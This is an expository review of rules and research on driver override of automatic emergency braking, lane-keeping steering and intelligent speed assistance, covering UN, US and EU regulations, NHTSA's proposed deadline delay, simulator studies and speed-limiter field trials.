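UN Regulation 152 sets AEB requirements only for speeds up to 60 km/h and, unlike FMVSS 127, allows some collisions. It also requires carmakers to give the driver a way to interrupt both the warning and the braking and, when applying for approval, to list the actions that count as an override.

The regulation allows an off switch but does not require one. Where a car has one, switching AEB off must take two deliberate steps, the system must come back on at every start, and the driver must not be able to switch it off above 10 km/h. If a car brakes for no reason on a motorway, the driver can override the braking but cannot switch AEB off until the car has almost stopped.

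The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which has applied to all new cars since July 2024, sets common rules for AEB and emergency lane keeping, a form of lane departure prevention (LDP). Drivers must be able to override both systems. Switching either one off must take a sequence of actions, and both must come back on every time the car starts. A separate EU regulation from 2021 sets out the details for lane keeping. Overriding it must take no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object. Switching it off must take two deliberate actions. Pressing and holding a button counts, as does selecting and confirming a menu option.

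| | FMVSS 127, AEB | UN Regulation 152, AEB | EU rules, emergency lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver override | Allowed but not required | Required | Required, with at most 50 newtons at the wheel |
| Off switch | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Actions needed to switch off | None specified | At least two | At least two |
| Reset at each start | Yes, except in some low-range modes | Yes | Yes |

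The General Safety Regulation also requires that drivers be able to silence audible warnings easily without disabling anything else. This could lead more drivers to leave lane systems on, since General Motors owners switched off lane departure warning (LDW) much more often when it beeped than when it vibrated. The regulation also requires AEB and lane keeping to be switched off separately, so a single button that disables both, even for one trip, would not comply.

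### The proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court to review the American rule on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the new administration froze pending regulations, so NHTSA (2025) postponed the effective date of the amendments it had made in response to the petitions from 27 January to 20 March. The deadline for carmakers remained September 2029, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the industry did not know whether, or in what form, the rule would take effect.

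On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's announcement, describes the change as an extension. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

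NHTSA was more optimistic about the technology two years earlier. In its response to the petitions, it pointed to a car priced below average that had avoided contact in all but three of the tests with vehicles and pedestrians. In those three, it hit the vehicle ahead at about 5 km/h or less. IIHS separately tested cars approaching a stationary target at 70 km/h. The share that avoided it in every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for 2024.

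NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models with AEB still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The IIHS result is consistent with this, because FMVSS 127 includes faster tests and tests in the dark.

NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which could test the assumption it made in 2024. It proposes procedures for checking whether AEB can detect its own malfunctions, something it refused to add to the rule in 2024. The announcement does not mention an off switch.

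Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, objected the same day. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the rule. The coalition argues that carmakers had over five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But many carmakers fitted AEB under the 2016 voluntary commitment, which required much less braking, so the 90% figure does not show that those cars are close to meeting the standard.

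Delaying the standard by two model years could still result in about 720 more deaths, assuming each model year that meets it saves 362 lives over the time its cars are on the road. The number would be smaller if some carmakers met the standard early, or if the extra time prevented crashes caused by false braking.

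## Simulator and test-track studies of drivers resisting an intervention

UN Regulation 152 requires that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking (AEB), while the American standard lets carmakers decide whether to allow this. Experimenters can compare the two options by giving some drivers a system they can overpower and others one they can't, then presenting both groups with the same hazard. Most such experiments concern steering, where the driver and the car may try to turn the wheels in different directions.

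### Stiff steering and cancelled steering

Much of this work comes from Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, distinguishes between a machine's authority to act when a person cannot and its authority to stop a person from doing what they want. Inagaki sees no serious concern about the first, which covers braking for a driver who has not reacted, but considers the second potentially controversial.

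When a driver starts to change lanes into an occupied blind spot, soft protection makes the wheel heavy, but the driver can still force it round. Hard protection cancels the driver's steering and keeps the car in its lane. Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, compared both with an audible warning in a simulator. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems. However, Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it is less certain to stop their mistakes.

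Soft protection can fail when the driver misjudges why the car is resisting. In an example from Inagaki (2018), a driver has one car in the blind spot and can see another further back. When warned against changing lanes, the driver assumes the warning is about the distant car and concludes that there is still room. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, concluded from a simulator experiment that wrong reasoning under uncertainty can reduce the benefit of soft protection.

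Hard protection can fail when the system does not detect a worse danger. In another of Inagaki's examples, a fuel tanker ahead brakes so suddenly that the driver can avoid it only by swerving. If the car cancels the swerve because another vehicle is approaching in the next lane, it hits the tanker.

*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) tested two designs within and beyond the system's limits. In a Honda simulator, 48 drivers moved out at 80 km/h to overtake a slower vehicle. For half of them, if the lane change was unsafe, the system sounded an alert and raised the steering wheel's resistance from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is about 50 newtons at the rim, the most force that EU rules allow a system to require for overriding emergency lane keeping. For the other half, the system disconnected the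 steering wheel and kept the car in its lane, while the driver still controlled the pedals.

Each driver met four situations. The system could handle two of them, both with a vehicle in the blind spot. The other two went beyond its limits. In one, a vehicle the system could not detect came up fast from behind. In the other, the system responded to a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone could hardly prevent that crash, so the driver had to steer.

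| Situation | Protection | Crashes with a vehicle in the next lane | Crashes into the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits | Soft | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Within the system's limits | Hard | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's limits | Soft | 23 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's limits | Hard | 20 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

The two designs had similar numbers of crashes, 43 with hard protection and 39 with soft. Hard protection prevented every crash with a vehicle in the next lane when the situation was within the system's limits. When the situation exceeded those limits, drivers with hard protection hit the vehicle ahead about twice as often as drivers with soft protection.

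Those totals depend on the experiment's equal mix of situations within and beyond the system's limits. Hard protection had 4 fewer crashes than soft protection within the limits and 8 more beyond them. At these rates, hard protection would result in fewer crashes overall only if situations within the limits were more than twice as common as those beyond them. This is a rough estimate, because the counts are small and hitting a stopped vehicle may be worse than a sideswipe.

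Drivers accepted hard protection more readily than soft protection in situations within the system's limits, and soft protection more readily beyond them. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that drivers accepted a system that acted on its own initiative as long as it could not surprise them. This may be why Itoh and Inagaki's drivers, who faced the hazard that hard protection was designed for, did not object to it.

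In a second experiment, with four groups of ten drivers, Alzamili tested an adaptive system that combined the two designs. It stiffened the wheel when the driver could see the other vehicle, and disconnected the wheel only when that vehicle was in the blind spot. Full hard protection prevented the most crashes, but drivers gave the adaptive system the highest ratings for trust and acceptance. Drivers with full hard protection turned the wheel further than any other group, although the wheel no longer steered the car.

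### Resistance without disagreement

When a car swerves to avoid an obstacle, the driver may resist without deciding to, whereas a driver who forces a stiff steering wheel to enter the next lane has at least chosen to change lanes.

*Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance* (Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulator test of automatic swerving at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Forty drivers were travelling at 100 km/h when a vehicle appeared 2.1 seconds ahead, too close for them to stop. For 30 of them, the system began turning the wheel left 0.7 seconds later, with a torque of up to 9.9 newton-metres. All ten drivers without the system crashed, but so did 18 of the 30 with it. Some had steered back or held the wheel too firmly for the car to clear the obstacle.

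Many drivers who resist may not know that the car has steered. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015) tested a similar intervention on 40 drivers in a simulator, without telling them about it beforehand. Most held the wheel strongly or steered against the manoeuvre, and about half braked. Most were unaware afterwards that the system had intervened, so their resistance, which Fricke and colleagues compare to a reflex, is unlikely to have been a judgement that the system was wrong.

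The timing also suggests a reflex. Schneider, Purucker and Neukum (2015), in *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, found that drivers damped the steering between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, sooner than the roughly 0.7 seconds a driver needs to sense and respond to a braking event. All the interventions they tested reduced collisions, but stronger ones were no more effective and made drivers overshoot more often. In a simulator study of how automatic swerving interferes with drivers' own steering, Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024) also found that drivers avoided more collisions with the system than without it.

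If drivers resist by reflex, one solution is to disable their steering briefly. Hesse and colleagues tried this on a test track with 45 drivers and a Volkswagen Passat whose steer-by-wire system sent steering input electronically, so the input could be blocked. At 50 km/h, an obstacle appeared across half the lane. Fifteen drivers had no assistance. For the other 30, the car started to swerve 1.6 seconds before impact. Half of these drivers could overpower the assistance. For the other half, turning the steering wheel had no effect for 0.5 seconds. They could then regain control by steering against the manoeuvre, and otherwise regained it automatically after 0.8 seconds.

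Every driver who could overpower the assistance hit the obstacle, as did every driver without assistance. On average, this assistance moved the car only 9 centimetres further sideways. When the assistance overrode the driver's input for half a second, 14 of 15 drivers avoided the obstacle.

A steering record from the connected cars could look like 15 drivers overriding the system. Braking can produce a similar false signal at the accelerator. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's page on AEB test drives, *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, explains that hard braking pushes the driver forward, so a foot resting on the accelerator can press it further down. The system it describes disables the accelerator while braking, so the car speeds up only when the brakes release. In a car that treats a deeper press as an override, the driver's forward movement could cancel the braking.

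### How far false steering carries the car

Hesse and colleagues also made the cars steer left when there was no obstacle. They counted a driver as having recovered if the car moved no more than 0.85 metres sideways. The table compares these results with those for a real obstacle.

| Experiment | How the car steered | Avoided a real obstacle | Recovered from false steering | Average furthest sideways movement in false steering |
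|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Overridable, no warning | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.20 m |
| Simulator | Overridable, after two tugs to the left | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.84 m |
| Simulator | Overridable, after a beep | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.36 m |
| Test track | Overridable, no warning | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.17 m |
| Test track | Driver disconnected for 0.5 seconds | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1.82 m |

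When drivers could overpower the system on the test track, its false interventions did no harm, but its correct ones did not help. With the driver disconnected from the steering, the correct interventions helped, but the false ones were dangerous. The lane was 3.2 metres wide, so a car that started in the middle and moved 1.82 metres would have more than half its width in the next lane. For safety, the false steering took place at only 30 km/h, and the same steering at a higher speed would have carried the car further.

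The simulator results show that drivers who can override a system do not always recover in time. All 30 drivers could overpower the false steering, but 20 left their lane while there was oncoming traffic. The maximum force was close to the EU limit for lane keeping. A limit on force ensures that drivers are strong enough to override a system, but they may still be too slow, particularly at 100 km/h. Lane systems usually steer more gently than in this test, which gives drivers more time.

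Disconnecting the driver for a shorter time, or returning control more smoothly, might improve the compromise. Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues (2014) analysed the test-track drivers' behaviour in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* and found options for improving the design. But the reflex occurs in the first few tenths of a second, so the car has to ignore the driver during that time, and a false swerve is already under way by then.

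### Alarms with a visible cause

Drivers may tolerate a system's mistake more easily if they can see what caused it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with collision warnings, which left the braking to the driver. Sixty-four drivers drove for about 27 minutes on a simulated road with a 35 mph limit and encountered 17 traffic events, only five of which required them to brake or steer to avoid a collision.

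One group had no warnings, and another had warnings only for the five dangerous events. A third group also received unnecessary warnings for the 12 harmless events, such as a vehicle ahead slowing to turn right. The fourth received 12 false alarms that did not coincide with any event. In each of the last two groups, 12 of the 17 alarms were therefore wrong. Half the drivers in each group also had to search through lists on a touchscreen.

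Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary warnings, slowing by an average of 12 km/h, and after 35% of the false alarms, slowing by less than 1 km/h. Some of that difference comes from the traffic, since people often slow down for a turning vehicle even without a warning. But drivers who got unnecessary warnings also braked more often at the 12 harmless events than the other groups.

Drivers' trust averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 with unnecessary warnings, 3.3 with accurate warnings only, and 2.5 with false alarms. Lees and Lee treat the first two scores as similar. In four of the five dangerous events, drivers who had received unnecessary warnings braked more often than the other groups, while those who had received false alarms slowed less and were more likely to swerve. In the fifth event, when a parked vehicle suddenly pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly. Collisions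 were rare throughout, so the experiment does not show that false alarms cause more collisions.

Drivers seem to forgive an alarm when they can see its cause, at least for half an hour. Lees and Lee conclude that designers should prioritize eliminating false alarms over eliminating unnecessary ones, but warn that unnecessary alarms may become annoying with longer use. Many of the General Motors owners in Flannagan and colleagues' study switched off their lane alerts, even though most of the alerts had an obvious cause.

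This priority may not apply to automatic braking. In Grove and colleagues' trucks, unnecessary braking was much stronger than false braking.

Lane departure warning systems can make some mistakes and still help drivers. *The impact of false warnings on partial and full lane departure warnings* (2016) tested systems with unreliability levels of 17% and 33%. Both improved lane keeping compared with no warnings, but the less reliable one helped less, and drivers preferred the more reliable one. *Influence of lane departure warnings onset and reliability on car drivers' behaviors* (Navarro, Deniel and colleagues, 2017) varied how many warnings were missing. According to a summary by Romano and colleagues in *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, drivers who received a warning late or not at all performed much like drivers without a system.

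More reliable warnings can also make drivers less careful. In *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, 43 people drove a simulator while doing another task. They responded to alarms from a less reliable system by leaving more distance to the vehicle ahead, but they came to depend on more reliable systems and followed more closely. Lees and Lee found that undistracted drivers with accurate warnings released the accelerator later in dangerous events than those with no warnings, possibly because they were waiting for the alarm.

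### Preparing drivers for an intervention

Drivers cannot always see why a car is about to act, so researchers have tried instructing them in advance. After the first drive in Fricke and colleagues' experiment, participants were asked to hold the wheel loosely when the scenario was repeated. Significantly more of them held it loosely the second time, which suggests that people can suppress the reflex, at least just after being told to. It is less clear whether an owner would remember such advice a year after reading it in a manual.

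A car can also prepare the driver just before it acts. In the DLR simulator, the two tugs came 0.7 seconds before the car steered and showed which way it would steer. Six of ten drivers recovered from false steering after the tugs, compared with one of ten after a beep. Hesse and colleagues had expected this, because a driver who knows which way the car will go can prepare to steer back. But the groups were small, and the tugs were not significantly better than no warning.

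Training allows a fuller explanation. In a third experiment, Alzamili had 42 people drive the simulator once a week for a month, starting without assistance. They then used the adaptive steering system after reading a two-page description, again after a half-hour lesson on its functions and limits, and finally after half an hour of guided practice. Over these three sessions, the reduction in crashes compared with unassisted driving rose from 67% to 100%. The reduction in near-crashes rose from 56% to 85%. (These "crashes" included any approach with a time to collision below 1 second.)

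Everyone took the sessions in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from repetition instead of the teaching. Trust and acceptance rose after the lesson but fell after the guided practice, even though drivers understood the system better by then. Training that prevents crashes may therefore leave drivers somewhat less enthusiastic about the system. Alzamili suggests that the drivers had learned how far to trust it.

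### Real danger, long use and rare hazards

Participants in a simulator cannot be hurt, and in Alzamili's training experiment they could not see or feel a crash when one occurred and drove on. A driver who forces the wheel round and hits another car under those conditions gets no sign that the system was right. On a real road, fear could make drivers pay more attention to a warning, but it could also make them grip the wheel harder. The DLR test-track study used a real car with real physical forces, but participants believed they were testing a new steering system and faced cones instead of oncoming traffic.

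Hazards and false alarms are also much more common in experiments than on real roads. In Lees and Lee's experiment, 12 false alarms over about 16 miles amount to roughly 76 per 100 miles, about 170 times the 0.45 found in a road test they cite. In Alzamili's first experiment, one in six lane changes was hazardous. Drivers who keep meeting hazards learn to expect them, which Alzamili suggests may be why even unassisted drivers crashed fairly seldom in the second experiment.

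If automatic swerving were as rare on the road as automatic braking was in the Cadillacs that Flannagan and colleagues studied, most drivers would be as unprepared for it as Fricke and colleagues' drivers were on their first drive. A false swerve could also be harder to handle on the road than in the DLR simulator, where drivers had already experienced the system once before it steered for no reason.

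Few simulator experiments last long enough to show how drivers' attitudes change with use. Alzamili's training experiment ran for a month but involved only a few hours of driving. Many General Motors owners stopped using LDW over thousands of miles of driving, far more than participants have driven when they rate a system after an afternoon in a simulator.

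## Speed limiters and drivers who mean to speed

Automatic braking and lane steering mostly guard against lapses, but many drivers who exceed the speed limit do so deliberately. For them, intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works against a choice they have made, and better sensors cannot remove that conflict.

Drivers sometimes speed by mistake, for example because they missed the sign at the edge of a village. A speed limiter can therefore help a driver on one road and obstruct the same driver on the next, where they mean to speed.

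### Four forms of speed assistance

Advisory ISA only informs and warns, while a resisting accelerator pedal also pushes back. *ISA Interface Study* (Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues, 2020) describes a pedal built for a simulator study that took about 20 newtons to hold in normal driving and up to 60 at the speed limit. The force dropped to 30 newtons once the car was 6% over the limit, so a driver who had pushed through did not have to keep pressing as hard.

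With an overridable limiter, the car stops responding to the accelerator when it reaches the limit. In the same study, drivers could override the limiter by pressing the accelerator through at least 30% of its travel within a quarter of a second. The limiter then stayed off until the car was back within the limit. A mandatory limiter works the same way but has no override, which makes it a form of hard protection.

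### The UK field trials

In *Overall Field Trial Results*, Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007) recorded what 79 drivers did with an overridable speed limiter in everyday driving. They fitted it to twenty Skoda estate cars and ran four successive trials, two around Leeds and two in the smaller towns and countryside of Leicestershire. In each area, one trial used private motorists and the other used fleet drivers, recruited through their employers. Each driver had a car for about six months, with the limiter off for the first four weeks, on for the next sixteen and off again for the last four.

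When it was on, the limiter cut engine power near the speed limit and braked if the car went more than 2% over. Drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by pushing the accelerator to the floor.

The table gives the 85th-percentile speed (the speed drivers exceeded for 15% of the distance) and the share of the distance they drove with the limiter overridden.

| Speed limit | 85th percentile before | With limiter | After | Distance overridden |
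|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 25.1 mph | 23.4 mph | 25.2 mph | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 34.7 mph | 32.2 mph | 34.8 mph | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 43.4 mph | 41.4 mph | 43.5 mph | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 52.8 mph | 51.0 mph | 53.0 mph | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 56.3 mph | 55.7 mph | 56.0 mph | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 78.0 mph | 73.7 mph | 76.9 mph | 16.3% |

(The 20 mph figures are the least reliable, because only about half the drivers used such roads and the distance was short. On 60 mph roads, which are mostly winding country roads, few drivers had been speeding in the first place.)

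The limiter mainly affected the fastest driving. On 30 mph roads, it lowered the 85th percentile speed by 2.5 mph but the average speed by less than 1 mph. The share of distance driven over the limit on those roads fell from 40% to 35%. That drop understates the effect, because the engineers had left enough engine power for hills, which let cars go slightly over the limit on level ground. Drivers relied on the limiter instead of watching the speedometer, so they often travelled just above 30 mph.

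Sudden hard braking was 38% less frequent per kilometre with the limiter in control, but only 43 such events occurred in all, too few to rule out chance.

After four months, the researchers switched the limiter off, and the cars' records showed that drivers went back to exceeding the limit about as much as before. Yet the drivers reported a weaker intention to speed than at the start, so their answers alone would have been misleading.

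### Who overrode the limiter, and where

Across all roads, drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance. Roads with a 70 mph limit, many of them motorways, made up 28% of the driving but about half of the overridden distance.

How often drivers override a limiter gives a rough idea of how much of their speeding is deliberate. Before the limiter was active, drivers exceeded the limit for 31% of their distance on 70 mph roads. Once it was active, they overrode it for 16%. Some of the difference was probably speeding by lapse or habit that drivers didn't care enough about to press a button. Some was also speeding slight enough for the limiter to allow.

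Young drivers overrode the speed limiter more than older ones, and men more than women. Drivers who had said beforehand that they intended to speed also overrode it more than the rest on fast roads, but not on 30 mph roads. Fleet drivers overrode it less than private motorists on 30 mph roads and more on 70 mph roads. In general, the groups that overrode the limiter most were also those that drove fastest without it, and so had the most to gain from it.

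Drivers also overrode the limiter more often as they covered more distance, with no clear levelling off. In questionnaires, the same drivers reported no increase between the first month and the fourth. The logs are better evidence than the questionnaires, so a short trial would probably underestimate how often owners override a limiter.

Drivers' opinions of the limiter improved even as they overrode it more. Their satisfaction dipped in the first month, then rose, and was highest once they no longer had the limiter. They felt safer with it in most situations, but less safe when overtaking or in fast traffic. At the end, 54% would have accepted the system in their own car if they could choose when to use it. Lai and colleagues put approval for fitting it to all new cars at 62% in their summary but 56% in their conclusions.

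Other motorists might be less favourable, because these drivers had volunteered and the researchers had excluded anyone with a drink-driving conviction or more than two crashes in the previous three years.

### A mandatory limiter in Tilburg

The Dutch transport ministry tested a stricter system in the city of Tilburg. Katteler (2005), in *Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation*, surveyed 120 drivers from one district who each used a car with a mandatory limiter for six weeks. The limiter restricted the fuel supply at limits of 30, 50 and 80 km/h. Drivers could overrule it only with an emergency button.

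Before the trial, 84% of the drivers supported the limiter. Support fell to 73% shortly before they received the cars and 65% while they were driving them, and was 68% two months afterwards. On these figures alone, experience with the limiter seems to have reduced their support.

Comparison groups led Katteler to a different conclusion. Elsewhere in Tilburg and the surrounding province, only about 54% had been in favour at the start. Residents of the test district had already received information about the trial by then, and the attention had probably raised their support before anyone drove a speed-limited car. This is called a Hawthorne effect, after a factory where workers' output rose because they were being studied. Support outside the district later fell to between 41% and 45%, so support among the test drivers ended about 20 points higher than elsewhere.

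Driving the car may not have caused that difference. Neighbours who never drove one, but had heard about the trial and shared the streets with the limited cars, were almost as supportive as the test drivers. The comparison is fair because the researchers had randomly assigned households in the district to the two groups. It suggests that familiarity with the idea mattered at least as much as using the limiter. Still, 58% of the test drivers said the experience had made them more positive, while 15% said it had made them more negative.

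Among the test drivers, 41% accepted the limiter but did not regard speeding as a serious problem, while 24% accepted it and did. In the province outside Tilburg, each group made up 22%. Nearly all the additional support among test drivers therefore came from people who did not see speeding as a serious problem, and Katteler expects such support to be less stable.

Acceptance of the limiter also varied by road, from about 63% on residential streets to 50% on main urban roads and 47% on secondary roads outside town. The English drivers also resisted most on fast roads. Drivers seem to object less where they can picture a child stepping into the road, although Katteler notes that most accidents happen on the secondary roads.

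The worst side effect was that drivers without a limiter followed the test cars closely, which put pressure on test drivers who could not speed up. An override would have let the test drivers give in to that pressure.

### Why the most effective form is the hardest to accept

In 2012, Lai, Carsten and Tate used speed data from field trials to estimate the safety effect of fitting every vehicle with each form of Intelligent Speed Assistance. *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reports these estimates as reductions in serious injuries of up to 29% for a mandatory limiter, 12% for an overridable one and 3% for an advisory system. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) gives the same percentages as reductions in injury crashes. The estimates come from a model, and no country has tested them by fitting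 every car.

The estimates imply that allowing drivers to override a limiter removes more than half of its benefit, even though the English drivers overrode it for only 9% of the distance. Those stretches probably included much of the fastest driving, when a crash is most likely to injure someone.

This also explains much of the conflict over acceptance. A warning helps drivers who want to comply but haven't noticed they are speeding. An overridable limiter also stops drivers who would like to go a little faster but don't care enough to override it. Only a mandatory limiter stops drivers who insist on speeding. Removing the override, the feature drivers object to most, accounts for 17 of the 29 percentage points of benefit from a mandatory limiter.

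A mandatory limiter may also create some danger. Lai and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers with a limiter overtook less often but abandoned more of their attempts. Those who did overtake cut back in more sharply and closer to the vehicle they had passed. Drivers might learn to attempt only overtakes they can finish within the limit, but they would have to learn this on real roads.

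Drivers sometimes prefer a stronger form, however. When Carsten and colleagues had 30 people drive with five versions of ISA, the drivers rated an overridable limiter the most pleasant and beeps and a vibrating pedal the most annoying. When they imagined having a passenger, who would not notice the limiter, they rated it even higher and the beeps lower. Unlike in lane systems, vibration was no less annoying than sound, perhaps because the pedal vibrated for as long as the car was over the limit.

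Each drive covered only about 14 km, and the drivers could not switch the systems off. Even so, the result suggests that drivers object separately to repeated alerts and to losing the final decision. A smooth limiter avoids the alerts, and drivers lose the final decision only if they cannot override the limiter. An overridable limiter may therefore annoy drivers less than an advisory system and still prevent more injuries.

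### How far over the limit

Drivers also tolerate the system more if it allows a margin above the speed limit. Reagan and Cicchino of IIHS surveyed 1,802 American drivers in 2023. They randomly assigned each driver to read about a warning, a resisting pedal or an overridable limiter, then asked whether it would be acceptable at different speeds.

| System acts at | Warning acceptable | Resisting pedal acceptable | Limiter acceptable |
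|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 mph over the limit | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 mph over | 52% | 39% | 34% |
| 10 mph over | 79% | 58% | 54% |

Acceptance depended more on how far over the speed limit a system acted than on whether it limited the car's speed or only warned the driver. A limiter that acted at 10 mph over was about as acceptable as a warning at 5 mph over, and more acceptable than a warning at 1 to 2 mph over.

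About 61% said they would keep the warning on, compared with 48% for the pedal and 45% for the limiter. These differences shrank when Reagan and Cicchino adjusted for other answers, including how useful people thought the system would be. But people gave those answers after reading about their assigned system, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect of the system's form. The unadjusted percentages are probably the better guide because the assignment was random.

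Most of the people who made these predictions had never used such a system. Nearly half of those who read about the pedal or the limiter expected to override it frequently. Actual settings also depend on the type of alert. IIHS observers found visual speed warnings switched on in 70% of the cars that offered them, but audible warnings switched on in only 14% of the cars that offered those.

A limiter that let drivers exceed the limit by 10 mph would lose much of its effect on ordinary speeding. On every type of road in the UK trials, the 85th-percentile speed without the limiter was less than 10 mph over the limit, so it would have had no effect on at least 85% of the driving. It could still prevent extreme speeding, which is common in the United States. About half of American drivers in a 2022 survey admitted to driving at least 15 mph over the limit on freeways.

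Reagan and Cicchino suggest a small margin near schools and in city centres and a larger one on motorways. This fits the pattern in England and Tilburg. It would also put the strictest control where pedestrians are most at risk, but regulators may not want to approve a system that openly permits speeding.

### The European requirement

The EU combines a small margin with a mild minimum requirement for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Its General Safety Regulation has required ISA on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. An early draft called for an overridable limiter, but the final rule lets carmakers install a warning instead. By the 2012 estimates, a warning provides a quarter of the benefit of an overridable limiter.

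Drivers must be able to exceed the limit and switch the system off, whatever form it takes. Like AEB and emergency lane keeping, the system must turn back on every time the car starts.

According to Reagan and Cicchino, a warning must start once the car has been at the speed limit for 6 seconds, and sooner if it is going faster. A system that controls speed must act after 1.5 seconds over the limit. In the American survey, only a third of drivers accepted a warning with so little tolerance. European drivers may differ, but the rule depends on them being willing to leave the system on.

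The United Kingdom has not adopted the regulation, but Auto Express points out that British drivers effectively get the equipment anyway, because carmakers must fit it for the European single market.

### Wrong limits and switched-off systems

ISA can also be wrong about the limit, which gives even drivers who want to comply a reason to resist it. The regulation requires carmakers to avoid or minimise errors in real driving. Awan (2026) reported in June that road tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, had exposed a gap in how approval tests measure these errors. Hyde reported in Auto Express that the systems failed to read road signs about 25% of the time.

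Official tests give better results because they measure accuracy over the distance travelled. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* explains that Thatcham instead checked the systems at each change of limit. Suppose a car meets 20 changes of limit in 40 km. If the system misses five of them and each error lasts 200 metres, the displayed limit is wrong for 1 km. The system is then 97.5% accurate by distance but only 75% accurate at changes of limit, where the driver most needs it.

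An error about the speed limit can cause a missed hazard or a false positive. If the car misses a new 30 mph sign, it gives no warning as the driver enters a village at 50. If it reads that sign but misses the one at the far end, it warns a driver who is within the limit. Which?, the British consumer organisation, lists signs for parallel roads, unofficial signs and digital signs as sources of error. In the UK trials, drivers reported braking more and checking the speedometer more often than they had expected, and Lai and colleagues suspected that misplaced limits on the digital map were partly responsible.

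Thatcham's chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, said that when drivers face such errors, the system "frustrates and distracts them, and they turn it off". That is plausible, but drivers often give another reason. In a survey by Which?, 46% said they turned speed assistance off at least some of the time, more than for any other driver-assistance feature. Most of those who disabled it felt they did not need it, whereas half of those who turned off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. More accurate sign reading might therefore stop only some drivers from switching speed assistance off.

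Other surveys give lower figures. Özkan, Rowe and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing drivers' intentions to use Intelligent Speed Assistance*, cite a 2020 finding that 30% of drivers with ISA almost never used it. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* reports that 16% of more than 500 German truck drivers said they turned ISA off, compared with 56% for lane keeping. Heavy trucks in Europe already have a limiter that caps their top speed, so their drivers may have less reason to object to ISA. All these figures are self-reported, and "some of the time" could mean one trip a year or every trip.

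Persuasion may help a little. Özkan and colleagues showed a leaflet and a short animation about an overridable limiter to about half of 1,029 British drivers, while the rest saw material about checking engine oil. The first group reported a stronger intention to turn ISA on, and a difference between the groups remained a month later. But none of these drivers had ISA, and in the UK trials a weaker intention to speed did not lead to less speeding.

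American complaint files are even less informative. Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025), in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, filtered more than two million complaints to NHTSA and classed over 100,000 as relevant to ISA. The total includes complaints about unintended acceleration and throttle faults, which can occur in cars without speed assistance, so it is not a count of complaints about ISA itself.

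### Limiters for convicted speeders

If the fastest drivers override limiters most often, a voluntary system will have the least effect on the drivers who cause the most danger. One response is to require limiters only for drivers with repeated or extreme speeding offences. Among the UK participants who opposed mandatory ISA for everyone, 87% approved of it for speed offenders.

Reagan and Cicchino describe how this could work in the United States. A court or licensing authority would require the offender to install a limiter with little margin and few or no ways to override it, much as some drink-drivers must install an ignition lock. By 2024, lawmakers in several states and the District of Columbia had proposed such requirements. Dutch researchers had already tested a limiter on serious speeders in a trial called Speedlock.

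Day and colleagues report that on London buses with ISA, the share of speeding, particularly around 20 mph zones, fell from 15–18% to 1–3%. New York City has also described good experience with limiters in municipal vehicles. But these drivers were at work, in vehicles their employers controlled, whereas a convicted speeder may be able to borrow another car or tamper with the device.

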